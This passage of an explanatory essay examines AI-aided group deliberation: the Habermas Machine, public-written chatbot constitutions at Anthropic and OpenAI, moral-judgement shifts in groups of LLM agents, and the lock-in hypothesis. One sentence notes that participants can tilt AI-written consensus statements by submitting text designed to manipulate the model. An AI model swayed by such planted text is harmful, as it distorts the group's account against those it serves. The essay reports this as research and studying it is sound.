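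Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can record a disagreement, and that people may endorse it as a fair account even if they don't agree with all of it. They also concede that private mediation gives people no chance to build trust. Whether a fair account or trust matters more depends on what the group needs. The panel's members will have to explain the policy to angry parents together, and a text that each of them endorsed alone may not prepare them for that.

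The machine also doesn't check facts. If all eight people wrongly believe that false alarms are rare, it will write a clear, balanced statement based on that mistake. Tessler and colleagues say that it should be only one part of a larger process that includes expert testimony, as an ordinary citizens' assembly does. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes another weakness of AI-written consensus statements in general: participants can tilt them by submitting text designed to manipulate the model.

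Results from groups of five may not hold for large groups. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested ordinary AI summaries of 300 opinions at a time, and every model represented minority opinions less well than other opinions. The average gap was small, at 0.036 points on the study's scale, but it appeared on every topic. These models did not use the Habermas Machine's simulated election or its critiques, which may be what protected minorities in the small groups.

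In their review, Tessler and colleagues propose handling larger groups in stages. A thousand residents would form 100 tables of ten, each table would agree on a statement, and the machine would then combine the statements of ten tables at a time. Residents could inspect each stage. But suppose 200 of the thousand oppose alerts and are spread evenly, two to a table. Every table might produce a statement in favour that mentions the objection in one sentence, so the next stage would have only statements in favour to combine. The final text could then leave out the objection of a fifth of the residents, even if every table had treated them fairly.

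*Habermolt* (2026) goes further and has AI representatives deliberate for people, who have limited time to read and reply. This saves effort but extends the machine's riskiest step, because the AI then predicts what a person would say in response to others as well as how they would rank a text.

### Asking the public how AI should behave

AI companies have used some of the same ideas to ask the public about their models' rules. In 2023 OpenAI funded ten teams to design ways for the public to take part. *Bringing AI participation down to scale* (Moats and Ganguly, 2025) reviews that programme. OpenAI also worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, which Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang had founded that year. Their first joint pilot asked the American public which AI risks concerned them most, according to *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* (Andresen, 2023).

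Later in 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project and Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, asked roughly 1,000 American adults to help write a constitution for a chatbot, which is a list of principles that a company uses to train it. Participants used Polis, a website where people submit short statements and vote on one another's but cannot reply to them. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast over 38,000 votes.

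Polis sorts people into clusters that vote alike, and in this case it found two. Anthropic favoured statements with support in both by multiplying each statement's level of support in one cluster by its level in the other. If 90 percent of one cluster and 40 percent of the other agree with a statement, it scores 0.36. If 65 percent of each agree, it scores 0.42, although the average support is the same. This rewards common ground, but a principle that matters greatly to one cluster can lose to a bland one.

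About half of the public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own. Anthropic trained one experimental model on each. The two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the one trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias. Anthropic kept its own constitution, but in 2024 it added a principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3.

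In *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to judge examples instead of principles. A third of them lived in the United States, and all could read English. Each person worked alone on 5 to 20 requests to a chatbot, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. OpenAI had chosen the requests because people might reasonably disagree about the best answer.

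OpenAI then compared the rankings with its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave. An AI model used the Spec to rank the same answers, and people agreed with its rankings about 80 percent of the time. They disagreed most over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80 percent figure is weaker support for the Spec than it looks. OpenAI notes that the ranking model had already learned from data about human preferences. Its rankings may have matched people's partly because of that training, rather than because the written rules matched their values.

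OpenAI used two procedures, rather than a vote, to turn the responses into proposed changes to the Spec. In one, an AI system looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed changes, and kept those that brought the ranking model's rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes. The researcher noticed that people would want a chatbot to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated procedure missed. This example is close to the school panel's question, and it is a reason not to rely entirely on a model to read people's explanations.

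OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. It adopted some for the next version of the Spec, put off others, and rejected others as wrong in principle or impractical. It did not ask the participants whether the proposals reflected what they had meant.

People in both exercises answered separately, so loud or senior members could not sway them. In the OpenAI project, they saw nobody else's answers. They also could not learn from one another, and OpenAI admits that they judged cases in isolation, without weighing one principle against another. For example, someone might approve of an explicit story without having thought about children using the same chatbot.

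In both exercises the company also chose the questions and decided what to do with the answers, so they were closer to consultations than to group decisions. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes continued investment in collective alignment but doesn't commit the company to following the public's view.

### Moral judgement in groups of AI agents

The school panel might ask its four agents to discuss the alerts among themselves and report back. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, found that such a group may judge differently from any of its members. They gave six models moral dilemmas in which harming one person would help several others. In some trials, a single agent rated from 1 to 7 how acceptable the harm was. In others, two or three copies of the same model discussed the dilemma for six rounds and tried to reach a shared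 judgement.

For all six models, groups rated direct harm, such as pushing one person to their death to save five, as more acceptable than single agents did. For GPT-4.1, this was clear only in groups of three. Overall, the odds of an agent giving a higher rating were about 1.8 times as high in a group. Ratings did not change significantly when the harm was indirect, such as flipping a switch.

Following the majority doesn't easily explain this shift. The members of each group were copies of one model, so they tended to start from the same view, and conformity should have kept them near it. Instead, their views moved in one direction during discussion. However, the single agents did not have six rounds of discussion, so some of the shift could come from writing more about the dilemma rather than from interacting with others.

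Groups of people show a similar shift. One recent study that Keshmirian and colleagues cite found that people in groups pay more attention to consequences, without caring less about moral rules. The explanation for AI groups is much less clear, and the shift itself is better established than any account of its cause. Keshmirian and colleagues report in their text that, across all the models, groups became more impartial between strangers and people close to them, but their figures for individual models appear to show impartiality falling in five of the six and willingness to cause harm rising in five.

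The shift isn't necessarily a mistake, since philosophers disagree about these dilemmas. But like the bias in the naming game, it wouldn't show up if the district tested each agent alone. An alert policy that exposes a few pupils to angry parents to help many others resembles these dilemmas. However, its harm is indirect, and discussion made no clear difference in cases of indirect harm.

### The lock-in hypothesis

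People's values also influence the models, which in turn influence people. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this loop could entrench beliefs. A model learns what people think and repeats it to them, they become more confident, and the next model learns from their greater confidence. The paper supports this with a mathematical model, a simulation, and records of chatbot use.

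In the mathematical model, one AI and *N* − 1 people estimate the same quantity. The people keep making new measurements of their own. The AI gives each person's belief a weight *λ*₁, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight *λ*₂. The AI's belief already includes each person's belief, but people don't allow for this, so they double count.

Suppose one person contributes one unit of evidence. The AI counts it as *λ*₁ units, and each person who then reads the AI's belief takes in *λ*₁*λ*₂. When the AI next learns from all *N* − 1 people, it adds these copies together. Each trip round the loop therefore multiplies the original evidence by

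(*N* − 1)*λ*₁*λ*₂.

If this number is above 1, the influence of early evidence keeps growing and soon exceeds that of anything new. The group becomes more and more certain of an answer that depends on its first few measurements, including their errors. With 100 people, the number is above 1 whenever both weights are above 0.1.

The result is less alarming than it sounds, because Qiu and colleagues prove only that the group will not settle on exactly the right value, not that it will be far off. The effect also depends on the AI adding people's beliefs together. If the AI instead averages them, so that *λ*₁ is 1/(*N* − 1), the number becomes *λ*₂. The loop then amplifies evidence only if people give the AI's belief more weight than its stated confidence deserves. Real training is neither purely adding nor purely averaging, so nobody knows which side of the limit today's models are on.

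For the simulation, Qiu and colleagues used 100 AI agents, each playing a person with an opinion taken from an online debating forum. In every round, another AI read all the opinions and wrote a combined view, and the agents then revised their opinions. All of them ran on GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model. The agents discussed four topics, including whether population decline is good for future generations. On every topic, their opinions ended up close together near one extreme.

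Ordinary averaging can't explain that. On one topic, opinions started out balanced around 0.5, the middle of the scale, and finished at about 0.9. Something else must have moved them, perhaps the model's own leaning. The agents may also agree more readily than people would. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026), AI agents that re-enacted human discussions agreed more often than the people had. The simulation shows how lock-in could happen among agents like these, but not that it happens among people.

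The usage data cover a year of conversations between about 167,000 people and versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Qiu and colleagues picked out the ideas about morality, politics or religion in users' messages and measured how varied they were. The variety fell over the year among GPT-4 users, as the hypothesis predicts, but rose among GPT-3.5 users.

The researchers also tested whether variety started to fall faster when the website switched to a newer version of a model, as it should if new versions feed people's own ideas back to them. On the main measure, it did after all three switches they could study, though other measures gave less consistent results. Among the most active 1 percent of users, all six versions of the analysis pointed to a loss of variety, but only two were statistically significant.

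Even a clear drop could have other explanations. People may ask a new version different questions because it is better at some tasks. What they type also isn't the same as what they believe, and the data can't show whether they became more confident or more mistaken in any belief. Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. They propose an experiment in which a browser extension alters a chatbot's answers for some randomly chosen users.

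If the loop is real, it also affects exercises like OpenAI's, because people asked to rank answers would be judging the company's models by standards that earlier models had helped to form. A company could look for signs of this by comparing the rankings of heavy chatbot users with those of people who rarely use chatbots, although the two groups may have differed to begin with.
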